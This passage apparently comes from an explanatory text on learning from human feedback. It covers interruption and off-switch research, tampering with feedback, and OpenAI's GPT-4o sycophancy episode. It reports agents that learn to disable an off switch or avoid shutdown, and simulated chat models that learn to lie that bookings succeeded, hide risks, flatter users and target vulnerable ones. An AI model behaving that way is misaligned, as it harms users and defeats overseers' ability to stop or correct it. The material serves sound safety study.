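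The proof uses the fact that advantages average to zero over the actions the policy itself chooses, so ratings of later actions add noise but no bias to an earlier action's update.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a small grid with a row of squares to avoid, much like the cliff walk. They ran each method 99 times with each of three kinds of simulated feedback.

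| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only for the goal and the squares to avoid | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, unless ratings also counted for earlier actions |
| A fixed rating for each action | Failed | Did best | Did almost as well |
| The advantage under the current policy | Did badly for most of the training, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Did badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

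Q-learning failed with fixed ratings because it treated them as rewards to add up. Every correct move earned 1, so an agent could collect a discounted total of about 50 by stepping back and forth forever, but at most 14 by walking straight to the goal. The last row is a favourable test for COACH because the simulated trainer gave exactly the feedback the method assumes. Feedback from real trainers, like those in the dog experiment, follows the advantage only loosely.

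One of the researchers used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the simpler ones but tended to forget them. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still, the trainer gave it a single reward and it drove forward. That reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER's estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for moving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which builds on COACH, notes that people naturally stop praising good behaviour once it has become routine. A method that assumes constant reward can then lower its estimate of behaviour that is still good.

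COACH needs a person to rate the agent throughout training. Christiano and colleagues considered this impractical for Atari games, where an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. A reward model makes training on that scale feasible, but it has to remain accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

### Asking about recent behaviour

Off-policy agents keep a large store of past behaviour, and developers have to decide which parts of it to show people. They often choose the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree most, because a person's answer should be most informative there. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that these clips often show behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to repeat. The answers may improve the reward model overall but do little for what the agent is learning now, a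 problem the researchers call query-policy misalignment.

To fix this, the method picks clips at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. The agent still learns off-policy, but half of each training batch comes from recent experience and half from all stored experience. The method also cuts each pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs with the same label, to get more training data from each judgement.

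Accuracy near the current policy matters because reward errors accumulate in the values. When the policy's visit frequencies stay constant over time, the total error in the values is at most ε/(1 − γ) + α, where ε bounds the average reward error on the policy's own behaviour and α bounds the network's average error in estimating values from the predicted rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the values, while the misjudgement of 5 in the earlier example could add 500. Asking about recent behaviour keeps the largest ratio of visit frequencies low, so a small error on the new comparisons is better evidence of a small error for the agent.

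Hu and colleagues compared the method with PEBBLE, a widely used off-policy method that selects clips by disagreement. A program that knew the true reward made all the choices. The table gives average scores at the end of training for four simulated movement tasks.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Recent behaviour | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
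| Two-legged running (cheetah) | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

Each figure averages only five runs, and the results varied a lot. On the two-legged walking task, the standard deviation was 163 for PEBBLE and 133 for the new method. The scores also reflect all three changes together. In a separate test on three of the tasks, the researchers changed only the choice of clips, and performance improved considerably.

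They also tried taking 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole store, in case older behaviour included something valuable that the agent no longer did, but performance fell. Using a very small set of recent trajectories didn't always help either, probably because the clips in each pair were too similar for a choice between them to be informative. On some tasks, progress stalled once the comparisons stopped.

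An on-policy agent that shows people its latest behaviour doesn't have this misalignment, as Hu and colleagues point out, but it needs much more experience to learn. Their method combines off-policy value learning with judgements that are close to on-policy. A program made the choices in the experiments, so the results don't show whether recent comparisons also help when people's standards change, though a person judging current behaviour can at least apply current standards.

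### Reweighting old comparisons

Collecting new judgements takes time and money, so developers of language models often collect comparisons once, on answers from an early version of the model, and train the reward model on those comparisons. As further training makes the language model's answers less like the early ones, the reward model becomes less accurate. The predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to correct for this shift in the answers without new judgements.

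Collecting more human judgements of early behaviour may not be enough to correct a reward model. Suppose the quality of a summary with x words is x − x²/80, which peaks at 40 words, and a simple reward model can only predict reward by multiplying the number of words by a constant. If the early summaries have 10 to 30 words, people will usually prefer the longer of two, so the constant will be positive however many comparisons are collected. The language model then learns to write longer summaries, and the predicted reward keeps rising after 40 words while quality falls, reaching zero at 80.

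Among summaries of 50 to 70 words, the shorter one is better, so the best constant for the new behaviour is negative. If the old data include a few pairs of that length, the reward model can learn this by giving them more weight. Ackermann and colleagues weight each comparison by how much more likely the current model is to produce that pair of answers:

w = [πnew(a₁|s) πnew(a₂|s)] / [πold(a₁|s) πold(a₂|s)]

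Here s is the prompt, and a₁ and a₂ are the two answers. If the current model is twice as likely to give one answer and three times as likely to give the other, the comparison counts six times. The method alternates between training the language model for a while and refitting the reward model with new weights on the comparisons.

Large weights are a problem here, as in other uses of importance weighting. The researchers' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest possible weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee therefore requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. The method also requires the probability that the early model would give each answer, which rules out comparisons whose answers came from an unknown source.

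The experiments used a large reward model instead of people to label the training comparisons and then to judge how often the final answers were better than reference answers. The table compares standard training with three rounds of the new method.

| Language model and task | Standard training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
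| Pythia, 2.8 billion, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The largest gain, on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, may partly reflect a weak baseline, since training that model directly on the stored comparisons reached only 64.8%.

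Much of the improvement seems to come from another change. Standard training penalises KL divergence from the early model, whereas the new method penalises divergence from the model at the end of the previous round. In a single-run test, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method.

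Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights heavily in these experiments, raising them to the power 0.001 to limit the variance. If two answers have 50 tokens each and the current model is 1.2 times as likely to choose each token, the original weight is about 83 million and the flattened weight is about 1.02. The reward model therefore stays close to the unweighted one unless the language model has changed a great deal. Powers of up to 0.03, which flatten the weights less, also beat standard training.

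Even with perfect weights, this method corrects only for changes in how often the model gives each answer. In the derivation of w, the probability that a person prefers a₁ to a₂ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels only if people would make the same choice now as when they first compared the answers. If they have come to expect more from a better model, as the trainers of the virtual dog did, reweighting can change how much each old choice counts but cannot update the choice itself.

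## Human interruptions and overridden actions

People who supervise a learning agent sometimes take over its actions instead of judging them. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, the outdoor job earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers had set a higher reward for carrying boxes because that job matters more, but the shutdowns taught the robot to prefer sorting even though nobody changed the rewards.

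A robot that could disable its own stop button would have the same reason to do so. As El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, installing a kill switch is technically easy, but training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid its use is hard.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

In the warehouse, the shutdown looks like part of the environment: the robot tried to carry a box and got nothing for it. Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead, so the data show a robot that took a different action, such as stopping. Their scheme has three parts. I(s) is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the state calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button. The policy πINT is what the agent does while interrupted, and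 θ limits how reliably it obeys. The agent's behaviour is then a mixture:

INT(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) πINT(a|s) + [1 − θ I(s)] π(a|s)

Here π is the base policy, which the agent follows when nobody interrupts it. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training have no lasting effect on this base policy. The agent should eventually act as well as the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again, no matter how often people have interrupted it before.

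For the formal definition, let V∗ₜ be the value from time t onwards of the best policy without interruptions, and let Vπₜ be the value of the base policy, also without interruptions. Both start from the history that the interrupted agent has produced. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and πINT, there is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and

V∗ₜ − Vπₜ → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

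A weaker version requires only that the average of this difference over time goes to zero.

Current guidance for AI agents uses the word more broadly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build those controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. These requirements apply to the controls, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's definition concerns what the agent learns from their use. An agent with tamper-proof controls could still learn, like the warehouse robot, to avoid places where people use them.

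### Two states and one interruption

Orseau and Armstrong show the problem in an environment with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, a also gives 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

Without interruptions, always taking action a earns 1 at every step and is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second reward averages at most 0.5. Even if every later reward were 1, the total would be at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75. Repeating action b in the first state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, because nobody interrupts the agent there. An agent that maximises its reward given the interruptions will therefore avoid the second state. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the uninterrupted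 optimum, and this gap never closes, so the agent isn't safely interruptible.

Whether an algorithm learns this policy depends on which next action its target uses. Suppose the table already holds the uninterrupted values, which in the second state are 2 for a and 1 for b. The agent takes a in the first state and earns 1, and an operator then interrupts it in the second state.

| Method | Next action in the target | Target for a in the first state |
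|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | a, which has the highest estimate | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| SARSA | b, which the agent executed | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe SARSA | a, drawn from the base policy | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

Q-learning leaves its estimate for going to the second state at 2. It still learns from the interruption by updating its estimate for action b in that state, where b earns 0. SARSA lowers its estimate for going to the second state. As θ approaches 1, this estimate falls below 1.5 while the one for staying put settles at 1.8, so the SARSA agent learns to avoid being stopped.

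Safe SARSA, which Orseau and Armstrong propose as a repair, changes one term of the update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ Q(s′,ã) − Q(s,a) ], where the base policy π picks ã

The action ã is what the agent would have done next if nobody had intervened, and the agent may never execute it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe SARSA are safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that ordinary SARSA isn't, even in the weaker sense.

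### What the guarantee requires

The proofs assume that every state can be reached from every other, along with the usual convergence conditions for Q-learning and SARSA. These include a finite table and trying every action in every state infinitely often while exploration fades. Interruptions can prevent the agent from trying some actions often enough. If someone stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never learn the reward for carrying a box. θ must therefore stay below 1, so the agent must sometimes ignore the stop button.

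One schedule that satisfies the theorem has the agent explore with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state and obey an interruption with probability 1 − c′/√n, for constants c and c′ between 0 and 1. If both constants are 1, then on the hundredth visit the agent has a 10% chance of exploring and a 10% chance of ignoring an interruption. In a state that always calls for an interruption, the chance that its choice is both exploratory and uninterrupted is therefore about 1%. By the ten-thousandth visit, the chance of ignoring an interruption is 1%, and the chance of an exploratory, uninterrupted choice is one in 10,000. This chance falls just slowly enough for such choices to continue indefinitely, because the sum of 1/n grows without limit.

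An emergency stop that fails one time in ten would be unacceptable on most machines. A smaller c′ makes failures rarer but slows exploration in proportion. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves the weaker property for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a program could simulate, though no real computer could run it. The paper offers this agent as a counterexample to the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because being shut down lowers its expected reward. At time t, the agent ignores a fraction 1/log(t + 1) of interruptions, which is still about 7% after a million steps if the logarithm is natural.

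Operators don't always want an agent to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. If people shut a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down whatever it is carrying before then. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### When another agent is interrupted

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely and accept the penalty. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely. Nobody interrupted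 Bob's car, and giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for single agents wouldn't solve the problem.

With several learners, there may be no single optimal policy to converge to, so El Mhamdi and colleagues define the property in terms of the updates. The agents must still explore everything, and the next update must not depend on θ, given the state, the agents' actions and their current estimates. Q-learning meets this condition if each agent learns values for combinations of everyone's actions, but it can fail if each agent learns values only for its own actions.

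Suppose an action gives an agent a reward of 10 when its partner cooperates and 0 when it doesn't. The partner would always cooperate, but an operator prevents it from doing so half the time. An agent that sees both its own action and its partner's stores separate values of 10 and 0, which remain correct after the interruptions stop. An agent that sees only its own action stores the average, 5, which is too low once the partner always cooperates again.

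If the agents can detect interruptions, they can remove the interrupted steps from their data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining transitions have the same probabilities as they would without interruptions. Some actions may still get more updates than others, so interruptions can influence which arrangement the learners settle into when several are possible. Orseau and Armstrong had warned more generally that deleting interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

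### A test without a table

The proofs don't cover function approximation. In an informal notebook, Möhn tried both algorithms on the cart-pole task, in which an agent balances a pole by moving a cart left and right. The cart's position varies continuously, so a table can't hold a separate value for every state. In the interrupted version, the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right of the centre.

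| Algorithm | Average position without interruptions | Average position with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA(λ), a variant that spreads each update over earlier steps | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

Both agents moved further left when interrupted, Q-learning slightly more than SARSA. The averages exclude everything after the cart crossed the line, which is why they are negative even without interruptions. Möhn found that the numbers varied a lot between runs, and raised questions from the experiment rather than drawing conclusions.

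The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because these interruptions ended the episode instead of changing the agent's policy, and they occurred every time. Ending an episode removes all later rewards, which lowers the value Q-learning estimates for moving right. A developer who stops an agent this way can't rely on the theorem, even if the agent uses tabular Q-learning.

### Which overrides an algorithm accounts for

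Leike and colleagues attributed the different responses of Q-learning and SARSA to one being off-policy and the other on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this label doesn't predict how an agent will respond to overrides. They add one function to the usual description of an environment:

P_A(a|π,s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

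The policy π is called the virtual policy, and the resulting behaviour is called the empirical policy. In an ordinary environment the two are the same. The function that maps the virtual policy to the empirical policy can represent a human override, a safety constraint, exploration noise or a damaged motor. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects what the agent would do in other states before letting it act.

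When actions can be overridden, SARSA has two possible next actions to use in its target. Virtual SARSA, which extends Safe SARSA to any kind of override, draws the next action from the virtual policy, while Empirical SARSA uses the action that was executed. Langlois and Everitt compare both with Q-learning and with evolution strategies, which try many slightly different policies and shift towards those that get the most reward.

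| Algorithm | How it learns | Overrides it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Uses the highest estimate in the next state | None |
| Virtual SARSA | Uses a next action drawn from the virtual policy | None |
| Empirical SARSA | Uses the next action executed | Later ones, but not one on the present action |
| Evolution strategies | Compare the total rewards of whole policies | All |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA converge to the optimal values of the environment without overrides, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Ordinary exploration no longer ensures this, because an override can block the action the agent tries. For Virtual SARSA, exploration must also fade to zero.

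They classify Virtual SARSA as on-policy because its next action comes from the current policy. If on-policy instead means that the policy under evaluation produced the data, Virtual SARSA becomes off-policy whenever an override occurs. Even under this definition, the label doesn't reliably predict how an algorithm responds to overrides, because Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies are both on-policy but respond differently.

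A one-step task shows the difference between them. Three actions have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the less likely the policy is to choose an action, the more often the environment executes it. Q-learning and both forms of SARSA always chose the action worth 1. The environment then executed it only about 2% of the time, and the average reward was −0.46. Evolution strategies chose the worst action 65% of the time and the best only 2%, for an average reward of 0.55. Empirical SARSA couldn't adapt because it accounts for overrides only on later steps, and this task had no later steps.

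Empirical SARSA can also have no stable solution. In another example, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 is worth more than 2 unless the policy chooses it with certainty, in which case the environment replaces it with action 2 and its value drops to −0.8. Action 3 therefore looks best only until the policy is certain to choose it, and then action 1 looks better.

### The off switch and the whisky

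Langlois and Everitt trained the four algorithms on two of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues designed. In the first, an agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One tile on the way has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, after 100 steps. A button on a longer route disables this interruption.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, while the detour to the button takes 12 and earns 38. A frozen agent ends with −100. The direct route therefore averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button. An agent that plans as if there were no interruptions will go straight to the goal.

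The second is a smaller version of the whisky task, in which the agent can stop for a drink on its way to a gold coin. After a drink, the environment replaces 90% of the agent's choices with random moves that tend to lead away from the gold. Langlois and Everitt checked whether each trained policy headed towards or away from the button or the whisky at its first opportunity.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
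|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what its designers would want in both tasks. The Virtual SARSA result for the off switch is less certain than the others, because some runs alternated between the two routes late in training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate in that task caused this.

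In both tasks, the agent enters a state where something else starts choosing its actions. The algorithms are not given any information about whether this is a supervisor, whose interventions the agent should leave alone, or damage that it should avoid. Q-learning's value for the direct route is useful in the warehouse because the operator wants the agent to plan as if it will reach the goal, but its value for drinking whisky is misleading because the agent will move erratically afterwards.

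The can-collecting robot shows both effects with the same numbers. Suppose that during training, eight out of ten attempts to recharge on a low battery turn into searches. Q-learning still values recharging at 12.41 if the log records the executed action. But if the log records the intended action, recharging appears to fail most of the time, and the robot learns to wait instead, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

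Recording the executed action is right if an operator caused the substitutions and will stop after training, because the robot should then learn to recharge, which will be worth 12.41. It is wrong if a faulty motor caused them and nobody repairs it, because a robot that keeps trying to recharge will then get only 7.89 from a low battery, and waiting is the better policy.

Leike and colleagues had to choose which action to record. Their off-policy agent, Rainbow, ignored the off switch only after they changed its code to record the action forced on it, "up", instead of the one it had proposed, "left". Moving up kept the agent in the same cell, whoever chose the move. Recording "left" would have made moving toward the goal appear to fail half the time, giving Q-learning a reason to press the button.

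Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA could pass both tests if the designer recorded executed actions in the off-switch test and intended actions in the whisky test. The designer would have to know in advance which overrides the agent should ignore. This approach also works only if an override depends only on the state and what the agent would do there. In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation but exploit a flaw in the reward outside it. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA tried to exploit the flaw in both places, and the supervisor stopped them.

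### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy-gradient method, on the off-switch task, and it learned to press the button.

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows mathematically that, in this kind of learning, a step contributes nothing to the policy's update if an override completely replaces the agent's action, because changing the policy wouldn't have changed the action. The policy can therefore remain unreliable in the states where people override it most.

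This doesn't make the agent indifferent to overrides, because the update for an earlier action still depends on the rewards that followed, and so reflects any reward lost to an override. In the off-switch task, the steps towards the button are still credited with the higher return they lead to, even if every frozen step is left out of the update. The effect resembles Empirical SARSA, in which the agent accounts for overrides on later steps but not on the current one.

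REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, doesn't fit that pattern exactly. In an appendix, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* tests it on the task that reverses the agent's preferences. REINFORCE chose the actions worth 1 and 0 almost equally often, and its average reward of −0.54 was lower than any other method's. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

Later research is mostly about keeping an agent competent when it is overridden, rather than keeping it from avoiding overrides. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to train simulated drones to reach a destination through moving traffic. A pilot or an automatic safety system could temporarily take over. The researchers left the overridden steps out of the policy's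 update, so the agent got no credit or blame for proposals it hadn't carried out. They kept these steps when training the value estimates, which therefore predict returns with the interruptions included.

Such estimates could give the drone an incentive to avoid being overridden. But the timing, length and type of each override were drawn at random during training, so the drone couldn't prevent them. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the agent can influence its supervisor.

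Conrad and colleagues did find a problem after the supervisor hands back control. The drone sees only part of the traffic and relies on a memory of what it has seen and done. During an override, this memory records the results of someone else's manoeuvres, and the risk of a collision rises afterwards. The researchers gave the agent two further inputs, the action it had proposed and whether that action was overridden. The best of three designs using these inputs cut collisions after an interruption by 74%, and mission failures due to interruptions by 69%, compared with an ordinary memory trained under the same interruptions. It performed no worse in uninterrupted flights. An agent may therefore need to know that it was interrupted to resume its task safely, even if it should ignore interruptions when deciding where to go.

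Researchers have also studied safety filters, which check every action and replace the unsafe ones. A filter that will stay in place after training is more like a feature of the environment than a temporary interruption, so the agent should learn to account for it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy. They prove that both approaches have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, but learning can differ.

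A filter can turn many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. Suppose it limits a robot's speed to 5. Proposals of 6 and 60 then produce the same movement and the same reward, so the agent can't learn from them that 60 is worse. Markgraf and colleagues found that this loss of information does more harm when the filter is part of the policy, though with suitable corrections that approach can match or beat the other. One common correction subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to how much the filter changed the action, here 1 for the proposal of 6 and 55 for the proposal of 60. This penalty is meant to teach the agent to avoid overrides, the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong wanted from human interruptions.

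*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of filter with five learning algorithms on two control tasks, and also found that a penalty helped. It advises recording the filter's action as the agent's own only with off-policy methods, because an on-policy update assumes that the current policy chose the action, when in fact the filter did. Recording actions this way let Q-learning ignore the off switch, but it can disrupt a policy-gradient method. None of these studies proves a counterpart of the Q-learning theorem for policy gradients.

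### Interventions as feedback

Some developers want the agent to avoid interventions because an intervention means it was doing something wrong. The simplest method gives a reward of −1 whenever a person presses the emergency stop and 0 otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how this can fail with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The supervisor stops it only if it descends too fast near the ground. It can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid interventions learned never to land.

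If the supervisor stops every action that an expert wouldn't take, avoiding interventions is enough, because only the expert's policy is never stopped. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, many useless policies avoid interventions too. Pronovost and colleagues choose among the policies that avoid interventions by penalising KL divergence from an earlier policy, such as one trained to imitate people. When the penalty is very weak, the method in effect rules out behaviour that leads to avoidable interventions, then prefers whatever the earlier policy was likely to do. It improved the policy across a wide range of supervisors, including those who rarely intervened, but it helps only to the extent that the earlier policy contains useful information about the task.

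Interventions also show the agent what a person did instead. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, the operator steps in when the robot is about to fail or cause damage, and returns control once the robot can recover. The method stores these corrections with earlier demonstrations and draws half of each training batch from that store, so that rare corrections aren't lost among the robot's own experience.

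A correction can prevent damage without being the best way to do the task. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined about 40,000 steps of human intervention and found that the actions were worse, on average, than those in ordinary demonstrations. In the states where people intervened, the fully trained policy chose different actions with values at least as high. People can't see the robot's whole policy, so they may correct it towards another strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. A robot that imitates every correction may learn a mixture of incompatible strategies. Q-learning can use these records, like data from any other policy, without copying the person.

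## Feedback that the agent can influence

A person who rates a chatbot or corrects a robot is part of the world in which the agent acts, so an action can earn better feedback either by doing the job well or by changing how the person judges it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and learns from the answers. Its ratings will rise if it becomes more useful or if it gradually makes the user easier to please, and no one can tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

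An agent can influence its feedback even when the judge is familiar with its behaviour, so this problem differs from the failures of reward models on new behaviour. It can also arise when the agent has no off switch to avoid. Training on-policy can make it worse, because the agent's action influences the rating and the rating then makes the action more likely. An agent that learns from stored data can't influence ratings that people have already given. But if an earlier agent influenced those ratings, the log contains high ratings for the actions that did so, and Q-learning will treat them like any other reward.

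### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from ratings by users who are easy to influence, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to especially good or bad conversations. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely. The next round used the updated model, so the ratings always concerned recent behaviour.

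Other language models played the users, in four settings with 128,000 different openings in total.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | The user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
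| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives better ratings after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| Politics | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The advice setting is the clearest case of influence, because the reply changes what the user does, which changes the later rating. In the therapy and politics settings, the users already wanted agreement, so the model exploited an existing weakness in their judgement.

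Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the therapy users reward this, while the rest preferred sound advice. The background descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to treat everyone else properly. It also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

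A model can raise its average feedback by targeting vulnerable users. Suppose 98% of users give 1 to sound advice and 0 to encouragement of harm, while the other 2%, the vulnerable users, do the reverse. A model that always gives sound advice averages 0.98, and one that always encourages harm averages 0.02. A model that recognises the vulnerable users and encourages harm only with them averages 1. The gain of 0.02 over always giving sound advice comes entirely from harming these users, but a developer who looks only at the average will see a slight improvement.

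Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. This is plausible because a general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The researchers also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

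These experiments show the effect of training with such users, but they don't measure how common such users are. All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what they would reward. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

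On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's most detailed account of the problem is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and to how recent the data were, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user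 feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

User reactions also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The A/B test wasn't an independent check on the training signal, because both depended on whether users liked the responses.

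OpenAI didn't disclose how many ratings it used, how much weight they had, or what the main reward signal measured. It also didn't explain how ratings of past conversations became scores for newly written responses, or which versions of the model users had rated. It didn't report repeating the training without the new signal, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. The company described its explanation as an early assessment.

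The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported a more definite diagnosis in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version daily. But OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged that the restored version was sycophantic too, so the April changes can't have been the only cause.

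The incident is evidence that real users' ratings can reward flattery. It doesn't show that the model had learned to change people's judgement or to pick out vulnerable users, as models did in the simulations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users come to dislike flattery, but it wouldn't remove the incentive in the personal assistant example, where the assistant earns high long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies its user.

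### Asking about a separately drawn action

Uesato and colleagues propose weakening the link between an action and the feedback on it. In their method, decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks a person to judge the other, k. The person's approval is meant to cover an action's long-term effects, so the agent maximises approval one step at a time, with a discount factor of 0.

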